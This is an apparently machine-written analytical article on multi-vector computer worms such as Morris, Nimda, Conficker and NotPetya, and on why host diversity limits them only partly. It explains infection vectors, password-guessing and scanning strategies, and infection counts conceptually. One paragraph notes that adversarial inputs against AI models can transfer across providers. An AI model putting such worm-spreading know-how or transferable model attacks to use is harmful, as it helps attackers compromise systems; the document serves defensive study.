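# Multi-vector worms and the limits of host diversity as a defense

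## Worms, vectors and the kinds of host diversity

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer on its own. One much-discussed defense is to use a mix of different kinds of computers, so that a worm able to enter one kind cannot enter the others. NotPetya, a destructive worm that began to spread through Windows networks on June 27, 2017, is a hard case for that defense. Fifteen weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaws the worm exploited. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack*, one organization had installed the patch on 97% of its machines. NotPetya still spread throughout the organization, because it also stole the logins of people signed in to infected machines and used them to enter other machines.

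The patched machines lacked the flaw that the exploit needed, but this difference did not protect them against a stolen login. Whether a mixed population limits a worm therefore depends on how the worm gets in and how the machines differ.

### Worms, vectors and exploits

Definitions of a worm differ in what kind of flaw, if any, it must exploit. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) described worms as programs that spread across the Internet by exploiting security flaws in widely used services. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) widened this to "security or policy flaws", which includes cases where the software works as its makers intended but the owner has allowed too much. A US government glossary entry reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Worm* defines a worm as a self-replicating program that uses networking mechanisms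 to spread, and does not mention flaws. This broadest definition suits NotPetya best, since NotPetya could spread by signing in with somebody's real password, which requires no faulty code.

Both papers distinguish worms from viruses, which in their usage spread only after some action by a user, such as opening a file. Weaver and colleagues concede that the distinction is not sharp. Several of the best-known worms both attacked machines directly and sent themselves out as email attachments, and the broad sense of "worm" includes them.

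A vector is a route by which a worm enters a computer, or host. It may be a software flaw, a guessed password or a shared folder that anyone can write to. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Only some vectors need an exploit. A worm that copies itself into an open shared folder, for example, is using the folder as its owner set it up.

Code Red, which spread in July 2001, had a single vector, a flaw in Microsoft's web server software IIS. A multi-vector worm has two or more and can use any of them against a host. Nimda, which appeared that September, is the standard early example. Staniford and colleagues list at least five methods: attacking IIS servers, mailing itself to addresses found on the infected machine, copying itself across open network shares, adding exploit code to web pages to infect visitors, and entering through back doors left by two earlier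 worms. A report in the trade magazine eWeek, *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* (2001), lists four, leaving out the back doors.

Counts of a worm's spreading methods need some care, because two methods can fail together. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists four techniques NotPetya used to move between machines: two exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and two ordinary Windows administration tools, PsExec and WMI. Microsoft's overview counts only two means of spreading. Both counts are defensible. A single patch closes the flaws behind both exploits, and the worm could use either tool only once it had a login. The smaller count is the useful one for a defender, because it is the number of separate obstacles that would have stopped the worm.

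Weaver and colleagues write that some of the most successful worms are "multi-modal", combining several methods to get past any defense that addresses only one type of worm, however good that defense is. Their term is broader than "multi-vector", since it also covers several ways of finding targets or several kinds of payload, but the same reasoning applies directly to ways of entering a host.

### How hosts differ

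The broadest difference between two computers is the operating system family. CISA lists only Microsoft Windows systems as affected by NotPetya, so a Linux server on the same network was not a target. Versions within a family also differ. Staniford and colleagues report that Code Red II, a later worm unrelated to Code Red that attacked the same IIS flaw, took over machines running Windows 2000 but crashed those running the older Windows NT instead of infecting them. Patch level is a still finer difference, since an exploit may work on one computer and fail on another running the same version.

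A machine's role matters because it determines which programs the machine runs. Code Red could not infect a desktop computer that had no web server. Nimda weakened that protection by spreading in both directions. Infected desktops probed for vulnerable servers, and infected servers passed the worm to desktops through their web pages. The browser version still mattered, because according to eWeek, copies of Internet Explorer older than 5.5 Service Pack 2 would download and run the file automatically.

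Machines with identical software can differ in vulnerability because of their settings. NotPetya's two exploits attacked SMBv1, an old version of the Windows protocol for sharing files. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) notes that machines were safe from the exploits if they had the patch or had SMBv1 switched off. Nimda's copying over network shares depended on shares that admitted the guest account, so closing those shares blocked that vector whether or not the machine was patched.

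Descriptions of host diversity can easily omit passwords and accounts because software inventories don't list them. According to Microsoft's analysis of NotPetya, people often work from accounts with administrator rights and keep sessions open on several machines, so a login stolen from one machine is likely to give the same access on others. An organization could run many versions of Windows with every combination of patches and still have one administrator account that gives access to all of them. Giving each machine its own administrator password would limit that kind of spread, but it would not stop an exploit that works without logging in.

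The last relevant difference between hosts is their position in the network. A machine behind a firewall may be unreachable from the Internet even if its software has many vulnerabilities, but this protection lasts only until something gets through. Staniford and colleagues observe that many firewalls in 2001 let mail pass and relied on mail servers to remove anything harmful, and that many of those servers recognized only attacks they already had signatures for. Nimda could therefore enter an internal network by mail during the first minutes or hours of the outbreak, then use its other vectors from inside. Code Red II could not enter by mail, but it could spread effectively after any breach. It picked half of its targets from the infected machine's /8, a large block of Internet addresses, and another three eighths from its /16, a smaller block within the /8. One infected machine behind a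 firewall therefore directed most of its attempts at nearby addresses.

Each of these differences stops only the attacks that depend on the feature that varies, so calling a population "diverse" without saying how its hosts differ leaves out what determines whether an attack succeeds.

The opposite term, monoculture, has the same weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* finds no agreed measurement or threshold for one. Ken Birman and Fred B. Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, report a more careful definition from a workshop in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), written for the US Air Force. It defines a monoculture as an environment in which most systems run apparently identical software components "for some or all services". By this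 definition, a company can be a monoculture in its email and mixed in its web servers, and an attack on one will go quite differently from an attack on the other.

### Reach

The reach of an attack is the share of a population that the attack can compromise by at least one of its vectors. Let H be the set of all hosts in the population, and let V₁, V₂ and so on up to Vₙ be the sets of hosts open to each of the worm's n vectors. Then

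reach = |V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ| / |H|

where the bars stand for the number of hosts in a set and ∪ for the union, which counts every host that belongs to at least one of the sets and counts it once. A host is safe only if it lies outside all of them. A new vector adds to the reach only those hosts that the earlier vectors missed, which is why EternalRomance added little to EternalBlue where a single patch decided the matter, while stolen logins added a great deal.

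For a single-vector worm, the union is just V₁. Weaver and colleagues estimate that Code Red compromised about 360,000 of the roughly 10 million machines running IIS, or about 3.6%. They add that these may have been nearly all the vulnerable IIS machines reachable from the public Internet. If so, the worm infected almost its whole reach. The other machines ran the same server program, so their patch level, settings or network position would then have been what protected them. Reach also depends heavily on the choice of H, and would be far smaller here if H were all computers on the Internet instead of all IIS machines.

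The formula has two complications. The first is that the sets can depend on one another. A footnote in Weaver and colleagues' taxonomy gives two benefits of a secondary vector: it can open more targets, or it can carry the worm across a defense such as a firewall. A mail attachment might infect only one desktop behind the firewall, but that desktop can expose hundreds of internal machines to an exploit that could not reach them before. Stolen logins can also make one set depend on another. According to Microsoft, NotPetya could take over only accounts with an active session on an infected machine, so a server might be closed to the worm in the morning and open in the afternoon because its administrator had since signed in to an infected machine. Each V therefore has to include every host that the vector could open at any point in the outbreak, from any machine the worm had taken by then.

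The other complication is that a worm's reach is only an upper limit on how many machines it infects, and an outbreak may stop well below it. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, mentions how quickly defenders produce and distribute patches and antivirus signatures among the reasons large worms do not infect everyone. Diversity lowers the upper limit. Quick patching also lowers it, but only for machines patched before the worm reaches them.

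A large reach can come about in two ways. An attacker may hold many exploits, each good against one kind of host, so that the union is large although each V is small. Or hosts that look different may share one flaw, so that V₁ is large by itself and one exploit is enough. Birman and Schneider note that every successful technical standard is a kind of monoculture, which is a reason to expect shared flaws even in a mixed population. For example, web browsers from competing companies all run JavaScript, the standard language for programs inside web pages. If the flaw is in behavior that the standard requires, changing browsers does not remove it.

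### Technology, configuration and trust attacks

Birman and Schneider also sort attacks into three classes according to who introduced the weakness. A technology attack exploits a programming or design error made by the software's maker. For example, a document may take control of a computer when a faulty word processor opens it. A configuration attack exploits a weakness introduced by whoever installed or set up the system, such as a factory password left unchanged on a home router. A trust attack exploits the trust that one system places in another, a weakness introduced by whoever designed the system or network. For example, an intruder may sign in to an office file server with a colleague's stolen password. The server works correctly and may be configured properly, but it accepts the password as proof of identity.

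The origin of a weakness gives a good idea of which hosts have it. A developer's error ships with every copy of a program, so differences in software limit a technology attack. Configuration mistakes vary from machine to machine even when the software is the same. Trust follows accounts and network connections, which often link machines that have no software in common. The workshop therefore judged diversity differently for each class.

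One worm can combine classes of attack. Nimda used a technology attack against IIS and a configuration attack against open shares, while NotPetya combined technology attacks with trust attacks. The scheme leaves out some cases, such as the back doors Nimda looked for, which were created by earlier worms rather than by a software maker, administrator or network designer. It is still a more useful guide to which kind of diversity might help than a count of operating systems.

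### Two questions about diversity

Supporters of diversity have sometimes stated its benefit in a limited form. Schneider and Lala (2009), introducing a set of journal articles on the subject, wrote that automatically created diversity makes it difficult for a single malware vector to cause havoc. Worms like Nimda and NotPetya use several vectors. Whether diversity also protects against them depends on how much the sets in the formula overlap in real populations, and on how hard it is for attackers to obtain vectors that reach different hosts.

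Organizations can also use provider diversity, which means using AI models from several companies instead of one, in the hope that an input crafted to make one model misbehave will fail on the others. Sometimes an attack developed on one model also works on another, which is called transfer. Attacks that work on several models might do damage that looks like a multi-vector worm's damage to a mixed set of computers, but the cause could be either of the two described above. An attacker who prepares a separate input for each model has many exploits, and each added provider means more work. If one input works on all the models, they share a flaw, and adding another provider with the same flaw doesn't help the defender.

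## Early worms with several ways in: Morris, sadmind/IIS and Nimda

The first worm to disrupt the Internet on a large scale already had several vectors. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on November 2, 1988, when the Internet connected about 60,000 computers. Two detailed accounts appeared within a few months, and they largely agree on what the program did. Spafford (1988) based *The Internet Worm Program* on three reverse-engineered versions of the code. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who preferred to call the program a virus, described the outbreak and an MIT team's analysis of the code in *With Microscope and Tweezers*.

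### The Morris worm

The worm had three routes into another machine. The first was through sendmail, which handled mail on most Berkeley Unix systems. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a sender name a command in place of a recipient, and the receiving machine would run the command. The option was meant for testers, but Berkeley and Sun both shipped their systems with it switched on.

The second route was finger, a service that answered requests for information about a machine's users. It read each request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length. The worm sent a request too long for the space, and the excess overwrote neighboring memory and made the machine run instructions contained in the request.

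The third was remote login. Berkeley Unix allowed a machine to keep a list of other machines whose users could enter without a password, and the worm used these lists. It also guessed passwords, as Conficker would twenty years later. The encrypted passwords on each machine were in a file that any user could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results without attempting logins that might appear in a security log. It tried an empty password, variations on the user's name, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the 24,474 words in the system's spelling dictionary. When a guess was right, the worm tried the same password on other machines where that person had an account. Spafford cites earlier experience suggesting that the simplest guesses alone might open up to 30% of accounts where users knew little about password security.

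All three routes delivered the same short program as source code, which the target machine compiled. This program then fetched two compiled copies of the worm, one for Sun-3 workstations and one for DEC VAX computers. The two machines had different processors, so neither could run the other's copy. The worm tried one copy and then the other without checking which type of machine it had reached.

| Route | What it required | VAX | Sun-3 |
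|---|---|---|---|
| Mail (sendmail) | Debugging option switched on | Worked | Worked |
| finger | Berkeley's 4.3BSD version of the service | Worked | Failed |
| Remote login | A list that trusted the infected machine, or a guessed password | Worked | Worked |

The finger attack failed on Suns because the oversized request contained VAX instructions, which only crashed the service on a Sun. The mail attack worked on both machines because it used ordinary Unix commands and both ran sendmail with the debugging option. In the terms used here, sendmail had a shared flaw, while finger would have needed a second exploit. According to Spafford, the code could handle more than two compiled versions of the worm, so extending the mail and login routes to a third type of Berkeley Unix machine would mostly have meant building the worm once more. Extending the finger route would have meant writing a new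 attack for that machine's processor.

Morris is the clearest early case of a worm that crossed machine types, but both types ran variants of Berkeley Unix. Differences between versions of Unix sometimes gave more protection than the difference in processor. DEC sold its own version, Ultrix, for the VAX. Eichin and Rochlis report that the Ultrix release then in use had sendmail's debugging option switched off and did not include the finger service. The worm therefore could not use two of its three routes into a VAX running that release, even though the finger attack was written for the VAX processor. It could still get in through remote login if the machine trusted an infected one or a user had a weak password.

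#### Closing one route at a time

Administrators found the worm's routes one by one, and until they knew them all, a machine that seemed safe could still be infected. On the evening of November 3, a member of MIT's network group noticed the worm attacking from a machine that he and his colleagues had believed immune because its debugging option was off. The worm was running under a user name that only the finger service used, which showed that it had entered through that service.

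Eichin and Rochlis rated the countermeasures that sites tried. Switching off sendmail's debugging option, repairing finger and changing weak passwords each worked only in combination with other fixes. Switching off mail did not stop the worm either, and it cut sites off from the messages that explained how to fix the other holes. Renaming the Unix compiler worked against every route, because each attack depended on compiling the short source program on the target. A worm's vectors may all depend on a single step, and a defender who can block that step does not have to know every vector. When Berkeley first recommended renaming the compiler, early on November 3, nobody there had yet worked out the finger attack.

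Passwords could leave a whole group of machines unprotected. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm entered one Sun workstation through a guest account with a weak password and a former staff member's account. It then spread to every machine in the center, and the machines kept reinfecting one another while staff tried to clean them.

#### How many machines it infected

The usual figure for the Morris worm, 6,000 infected computers or 10% of the Internet, has very little evidence behind it. On the night of November 3, two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 machines, and gave an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied it to the whole Internet, and some then wrote that "at least" 6,000 machines had been infected.

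*Computer Security* (1989), from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the number as "up to 6,000", which may go back to the same guess. Spafford wrote only of "thousands of machines". Local reports varied a good deal. According to one from Stanford, the worm infected most of the campus's Unix machines, which apparently numbered about 2,500. If that is right, Stanford alone accounted for more than a fifth of the 6,000. The order of magnitude is probably sound, but the 10% figure is too uncertain to use as a measurement of the worm's reach.

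It is better established that most machines escaped, and Eichin and Rochlis concluded from this that "Diversity is good." The worm attacked the most widespread operating system on the Internet and the two most popular types of machine, yet most computers on the network were never in danger. They compared this variety to genetic diversity in biology and thought that a wider range of implementations would probably help. As a small example, the worm singled out the gateways between networks for attack, but MIT's gateways ran the university's own software instead of Unix.

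Diversity was not the only limit on the worm's spread, because the worm was also badly written. Spafford found an error that stopped it from infecting machines it had identified on its own local network. It sometimes skipped machines that refused a remote login connection, including mail servers that the sendmail attack might have opened. Its author had also never written a finger attack for Suns. A better-written program with the same three routes would have reached more of the same mixed population. If the mail attack worked on a computer of some third type, the worm could not infect it, but the computer still spent time trying to assemble two programs that it could not run.

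### sadmind/IIS

The sadmind/IIS worm, which appeared in May 2001, went further than Morris by attacking two unrelated operating systems. It is named after its targets: sadmind, an administration service on Sun's Solaris version of Unix, and Microsoft's web server IIS. The worm spread among Solaris machines and used them to attack Windows web servers.

It is safer to describe sadmind/IIS as a Solaris worm that broke into Windows servers than as a worm that infected both systems. For the purpose of tracking spread, a machine is infected if it runs a copy of the worm that goes on to attack others. On the Windows servers, later advisories record a back door, a file that lets any intruder who knows of it run commands. A back door proves that someone broke into the server, but not that the server passed the worm on.

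The sadmind/IIS worm is still evidence against relying on two operating systems, since an organization with both could lose machines of both kinds to one program. However, replacing the Solaris machines would have removed the base from which the worm attacked Windows servers in the same organization. The back doors outlasted the outbreak, and four months later Nimda used them as one of its vectors.

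### Nimda's five mechanisms

Nimda began to spread on September 18, 2001. eWeek reported that many observers at first thought they were seeing an email virus and a separate worm like Code Red. CERT/CC, the computer emergency center at Carnegie Mellon University, published *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) the same day. The advisory described a single program with five ways of spreading, each of which reached some machines that the other four would have missed.

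**Email** let Nimda reach desktop computers that ran no server and shared no files. The message looked empty but carried an attached program labeled as a sound file. On machines that used certain older versions of Internet Explorer to display mail, opening or even previewing the message ran the program. A patch fixed that flaw, but the user of a patched machine could still start the worm by opening the attachment. Nimda took addresses from the infected machine and repeated the mailing every ten days. It also had its own code for sending mail. According to *W32/Nimda.A.mm Worm Analysis Practical* (Vecchio-Flaim, 2001), a paper written for a security certification, this code let it send messages from machines with no mail program installed.

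**Open network shares** let Nimda reach the computers of people who used the same file server as an infected colleague, even if they deleted every suspicious message. The worm copied itself into every folder the infected user could change, and selecting a copy in Windows with the preview option on could be enough to run it. Vecchio-Flaim also describes a less visible method, in which the worm left a hidden file, named after a standard Windows component, in folders that held documents. When somebody opened an ordinary document from such a folder, Word loaded the hidden file too.

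By the same account, Nimda also created a share for the infected machine's main drive and gave the guest account administrator rights with a blank password. A computer whose owner had never shared a folder could therefore infect its neighbors, and the set of hosts reachable through this vector grew as the worm spread.

**Browsing of compromised sites** exposed the desktops of people whose only connection to an infected organization was visiting its website. Nimda added a few lines of JavaScript to the web pages on each server it infected, which made visitors' browsers download a copy of the worm. Some browsers then ran it automatically. Switching off JavaScript, as CERT/CC advised, blocked this route but did not stop copies that arrived by mail.

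The IIS directory traversal flaw let the worm infect web servers that nobody was using to read mail or visit websites. Through it, an outsider could run programs outside the folders the server was meant to share. The attack needed no user action and gave the worm full control of the server, whereas on a desktop the worm had only the rights of whoever triggered it. Patches for the flaw had been available for months.

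Nimda entered some servers through back doors left by Code Red II and sadmind/IIS, because their administrators had installed the patches too late. A patch repairs the flaw an earlier worm used but does not remove the back door. If Code Red II had infected a server in August and the owner had patched it the following week, the directory traversal attack would fail, but Nimda could still enter through the back door. CERT/CC considered erasing the drives and reinstalling everything the only safe way to recover from a compromise.

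These categories overlapped. Many servers probably had both the flaw and a back door, and an office desktop might have been open to mail, shares and the web at once. None of Nimda's five mechanisms needed a previously unknown flaw, because they used weaknesses that were already public or that other worms had created.

#### From the mailbox to the internal network

Email mattered more to Nimda's spread than its share of infections would suggest, because it carried the worm past firewalls to desktops that could scan the internal network. An infected desktop chose about half of its targets from addresses that matched the first two of the four numbers in its own address, a quarter from addresses that matched the first number, and the rest at random. The first group is a block of 65,536 addresses, where an organization's machines are likely to be concentrated. If a company had 50 vulnerable web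 servers in the same block as the infected desktop, a worm that picked addresses at random from the whole Internet would need about 86 million attempts on average to hit one, even with no firewall in the way. Nimda, starting from the desktop, would need about 2,600.

Once the worm had infected an internal server, it altered the web pages there and copied itself to any network shares it could reach. Employees who opened the company's internal website or shared folders could then become infected, and their machines would start scanning too. One employee's mistake with an email, or one unpatched copy of Internet Explorer, was enough to start this sequence.

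The advice on filtering had the same limit. In its revised advisory, CERT/CC (2001) recommended that organizations block incoming web connections to machines not meant to be public servers, so that infected machines outside the network could not scan those inside. It also recommended blocking TFTP, the protocol an attacked server used to fetch its copy of the worm. Both filters worked at the network's border, so neither stopped an infected desktop from attacking a vulnerable server on the inside. An organization would have needed similar filters between its own departments.

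### How far Nimda spread

The best measurements come from Staniford and colleagues, who used records of attempted web attacks on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's network. On September 18, probes from machines confirmed to have Nimda rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 per second within half an hour. The total probe rate was about three times as high, but the researchers excluded the rest because it might have come from Code Red.

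Over the following months, the laboratory recorded attacks from 63,000 different machines infected with Nimda. The numbers since July were 139,000 for Code Red and 125,000 for Code Red II. Nimda had the lowest count even though it had five mechanisms and the others had one each. Staniford and colleagues warn that its count may be too low, because the laboratory counted only machines that launched web attacks against it. A machine that passed the worm on by mail or through a shared folder, but whose web probes never left its own company's network, would not appear in the count.

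About 20,000 machines attacked the laboratory with two of the three worms, and about 1,000 with all three. Even if all of these had Nimda, about 42,000 of the 63,000 Nimda machines, or two thirds, had never attacked the laboratory with either version of Code Red. This fits the idea that Nimda's extra vectors let it infect machines that the earlier worms could not, but does not prove it, because a machine may have had Code Red without ever probing the laboratory, and some machines change their network address.

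Other estimates are higher but harder to check. The antivirus company Trend Micro counted about 180,000 infected machines by the end of the first week, and the security company Network Associates thought the total might eventually reach 2 million. Vecchio-Flaim repeats a report of more than a million without giving its origin. None of these figures shows how many infections came through each vector.

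### Nimda and Code Red

Code Red used only one exploit, which targeted IIS. According to CERT/CC's *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001), an infected server sent the exploit to other machines that accepted web connections, and each newly infected server did the same.

Single-vector worms quickly lose potential victims once owners begin to patch. Code Red stopped spreading by design at the end of July 19 and started again on August 1, so Staniford and colleagues could compare the same worm before and after many owners had patched. They fitted an epidemic model to each outbreak. In the early stages, an infected server found about 1.8 new victims per hour in July but only about 0.7 in August. Since the code had not changed, they concluded that a little less than 40% as many servers were vulnerable as before. Owners had patched more than half of the vulnerable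 servers in eleven days.

No single patch could have done the same to Nimda. An administrator who had patched IIS still had to deal with old back doors, outdated browsers, open shares and employees who opened attachments, because any one of these could let the worm in.

Nimda could infect only Windows computers, however, namely desktops running Windows 95, 98, ME, NT or 2000 and servers running NT or 2000. All five mechanisms delivered the same Windows program, which a Unix or Macintosh computer could not run even if it received the email or visited an altered website. Nimda spread despite differences in role, patching and network position, but its success is weak evidence about whether a mix of operating systems would have limited it. An organization with half its desktops on a non-Windows system would have kept that half free of infection, whatever the state of its patches or firewall.

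The outbreak could still have affected those machines. CERT/CC received reports that the volume of Nimda's scanning and email had made networks unusable, and uninfected computers on those networks lost their connections too.

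## Conficker and the effect of adding vectors

Nimda had all its vectors from the first day, so its spread cannot show what each one added. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, comes closer to a natural experiment. Its first version, variant A, had one vector. Variant B, which appeared a little over five weeks later, had the same vector and two more, and infected more machines. The new vectors are the obvious explanation for the increase, though the two variants also differed in other ways and all the counts of infected machines are rough.

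### Variant A and a single flaw

Variant A exploited a flaw in the Windows service that handles file and printer sharing. Microsoft had released a patch, in bulletin MS08-067, on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the worm began to spread widely. An infected machine sent a crafted request to network port 445, which the service listens on. An unpatched machine that received the request ran the code inside it without requiring a login, downloaded a copy of the worm from the infected machine and began looking for other machines to infect.

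Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, list Windows 2000, XP, Server 2003 and Vista as vulnerable to the exploit. Machines that installed updates automatically were safe, but a firewall did not necessarily help, because many users had set theirs to allow file and printer sharing. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009.

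Within a day, variant A found most of the machines it could infect. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, monitored a large block of nearly unused Internet addresses, where most traffic comes from programs scanning for victims. Before November 21, at most 3,222 addresses an hour had scanned the block on port 445. By early evening on November 21, the hourly count was 114,911. In the weeks before variant B, it peaked at 145,586 on December 1.

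### What variant B added

Variant B, which appeared on December 29, kept the exploit and added two vectors, each of which let it infect a group of hosts that variant A could not.

**Passwords on network shares.** Windows has hidden administrative shares, which let administrators manage a machine's files over the network. Variant B tried to open these shares on other machines with a list of more than 240 common passwords. Microsoft (2012) lists "admin", "admin123" and "12345" among them. If a password worked, the worm copied itself to the share and ran the copy. The patch did not stop this method, just as it did not stop NotPetya from using stolen logins. For example, suppose one unpatched laptop brought Conficker into an office where every other computer had the patch. Variant A could not spread from the laptop, but variant B could infect any computer whose administrator password was on its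 list.

**Removable drives.** Variant B also copied itself to USB sticks and other removable drives, along with a file that set the options Windows showed when someone plugged in the drive. The option that ran the worm was labeled "Open folder to view files", so a user who only wanted to see the drive's contents could start it by mistake. This vector didn't require an unpatched flaw, a weak password or a network, so it could infect a computer that had never been connected to the Internet. Turning off Autorun, the Windows feature that acted on the file, blocked this vector.

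Like Nimda's emails, a USB drive could carry the worm past a company's firewall, where it could spread through the other two vectors. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran report in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that a programming error kept two of the 32 bits in every randomly chosen address fixed, so both variants' random scans missed three quarters of all Internet addresses. Variant A could reach machines at those addresses only by scanning from an infected machine nearby, but variant B could also reach them on a USB drive.

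Later releases mostly changed how Conficker's operators could control infected machines. A revision of B that SRI received in February 2009 gave the operators two new ways to send programs to those machines. Variant C, which followed in March, let infected machines pass updates to one another. The change from A to B is therefore the useful one for studying the effect of adding infection vectors.

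### Counting the infected machines

Researchers could count Conficker infections through the worm's update system. Each day, every infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. The list depended only on the date and the variant, so researchers could predict it, register some of the names and record which IP addresses connected. The SRI team did this for variant A on 17 days in December and January, and for variant B on seven days in January.

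| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared | November 21, 2008 | December 29, 2008 |
| Vectors | MS08-067 exploit | MS08-067 exploit, network shares, removable drives |
| Days monitored | 17 | 7 |
| Addresses recorded in total | 4.7 million | 6.7 million |
| Estimated active infections | Under 1 million | Under 3 million |

The totals are much larger than the estimates because many Internet providers periodically give customers new addresses, so the same infected computer is logged again under each new address. Asghari and colleagues note that a German subscriber's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep one for months. Their own records, which cover all variants over a longer period, contain 223 million addresses for 2009 alone.

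Porras and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale. The number of addresses infected with variant A that connected each day was stable at about 500,000, yet the cumulative total grew by about 100,000 a day. They suspected that much of this growth came from machines that were already infected and had changed addresses. To limit the effect, they counted the addresses that appeared within any three-day period, about 1 million for variant A, and treated this as a reasonable upper bound on the number of infections.

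The SRI researchers also thought the press figures were most likely too high. A Computerworld headline of January 16, 2009, put the number of infected PCs at 9 million. The security company F-Secure had proposed estimating the size of the outbreak from a counter in the worm, which recorded how many other machines each infected machine had infected. However, Conficker could reinfect a machine, and each reinfection raised the counter. When they added up the counters for only seven countries, they got more than 27 million infections.

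Some errors make the counts too low. Several computers in a home or office often share one public address, so they appear in the log as one. For January 25, 2009, Aben compared 1.51 million addresses that had contacted Conficker's domains with 1.27 million that had scanned the unused block, and found only 580,722 in both data sets. Some of the mismatch came from traffic unrelated to Conficker, but Aben thought the number of infected machines missing from both could be significant.

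The most problematic gap in the comparison between Conficker A and B is the omission of machines without an Internet connection. They could not contact any domain, so the count left out many of the machines that only the removable-drive vector could reach.

### Did the new vectors cause the growth?

It is reasonable to think that the new vectors helped variant B spread. Variant A had leveled off within days of its release. Variant B used the same exploit after owners had had five more weeks to install the patch, yet two to three times as many addresses contacted its domains each day. If the exploit had been its only vector, one would expect variant B to have had fewer computers to infect. Porras and colleagues wrote that the two additions "might have largely contributed" to variant B's spread. According to eWeek's *Why the Conficker Worm Is Still Plaguing Windows Users*, researchers at the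 security company SecureWorks also speculated that USB devices had helped, but neither group had measured the effect.

One of the other differences, variant A's avoidance of Ukraine, can explain a good part of the gap. Variant A skipped Ukrainian addresses and shut itself down on machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. Variant B dropped these restrictions. In its census, SRI counted about 35,000 Ukrainian addresses for A and 256,000 for B. The Russian count rose from 229,000 to 719,000, and the researchers thought the keyboard check had also protected some Russian machines. The two countries account for 35% of variant B's lead in total addresses. The new vectors may have produced some of that increase too, but the census cannot separate the two causes.

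Variant B also tried to shut down antivirus programs on the machines it infected. If this delayed removal, the number of active infections would grow even without a rise in new infections per day. Variant B also contacted its domains every two hours instead of every three, so a computer that was on only briefly may have been more likely to be counted.

Variant B may have replaced variant A on some machines. Conficker repaired the flaw in the memory of each infected computer, which kept other attackers out, but it deliberately let other copies of Conficker in. About 1 million addresses, or 15% of variant B's total, appeared in the census with both variants. Two computers sharing an address could produce the same record, so the number of replacements is uncertain. Variant A's daily numbers had stabilized instead of collapsing, which suggests that replacement was not the main source of growth.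 The SRI team had also not confirmed any use of the domain system to send out updates.

Additional patching before variant B's release should have slowed its spread, so a simple comparison may understate the effect of the new vectors. However, variant B appeared just before New Year, and part of the rise in early January could have come from office workers switching their computers back on.

Porras and colleagues also cite the daily rhythm of the scanning, but this evidence is weak. The traffic that reached their monitored network was fairly steady under variant A and began to rise and fall strongly each day once variant B appeared. They attributed the change to vectors that depend on people, such as USB drives. Aben, however, found a consistent daily cycle on the San Diego network from late November, when only variant A existed. People switching computers on in the morning and off at night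 would produce such a cycle with any vector.

Results from individual countries are mixed. In the United States, the census has 121,000 addresses for variant A and 75,000 for variant B, and variant A also led in Argentina, Chile and Taiwan. Variant A was monitored for longer, which could explain its lead, since changing addresses had more time to inflate its total. The longer monitoring could equally obscure an advantage for variant B in other countries.

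### Infections by vector

A better test would record how each machine became infected. For the first months of the outbreak, the scanning error provides a partial substitute. The error limited random scans to a quarter of Internet addresses, so Aben checked what share of newly scanning machines had addresses in that quarter. Before the outbreak the share was about 25%, as expected by chance. In the early hours of November 21 it jumped to over 70%, which suggests that variant A was spreading mainly by random scanning. The share then fell slowly but stayed well above 25%.

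Aben attributed the decline partly to other vectors and partly to changing and shared addresses. The test shows that the original vector remained important. However, even the part of the decline attributed to other vectors does not measure spread through passwords or USB sticks, because both variants also used the exploit against nearby machines, including those that random scans missed.

*Microsoft SIR 2012* (Kandek, 2012) summarizes direct figures by vector for late 2011. Microsoft's researchers identified the method used in each attempt from the traces Conficker left. On Windows XP, the exploit accounted for 43% of attempts, three years after the patch. Password attacks made up between 54% and 89%, a range that presumably reflects different versions of Windows. On company computers, passwords accounted for more than 90%, the exploit had fallen to 12% even on Windows XP, and infection through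 removable drives had almost disappeared.

Press reports often presented these numbers as shares of infections. Dark Reading's *Microsoft*, for example, reported that 92% of infections came through weak or stolen passwords. But according to Kandek, the data included both successful and unsuccessful attempts, and Microsoft labels its chart for company computers as blocked attempts. A machine whose security software blocks the worm can record many attempts without being infected. The password category also includes both stolen and guessed credentials, so it doesn't measure the password list alone.

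The 2011 data are good evidence that the later vectors widened the worm's reach. Every copy of Windows 7 included the MS08-067 patch, so variant A's exploit could not have worked on it, yet Microsoft recorded attempts against Windows 7 machines by other methods. The data are much weaker evidence of how the worm spread in January 2009. By 2011 many owners had patched or replaced their old machines, which would raise the share of password attacks even if passwords had played a small part at the start. The new vectors probably contributed to variant B's growth, but there is no sound basis for saying whether they caused most of it.

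### The slow decline

Conficker persisted after its operators lost interest in it. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers took control of the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions, which cut the operators off from most of those machines. This did not remove the worm, which could keep spreading without instructions.

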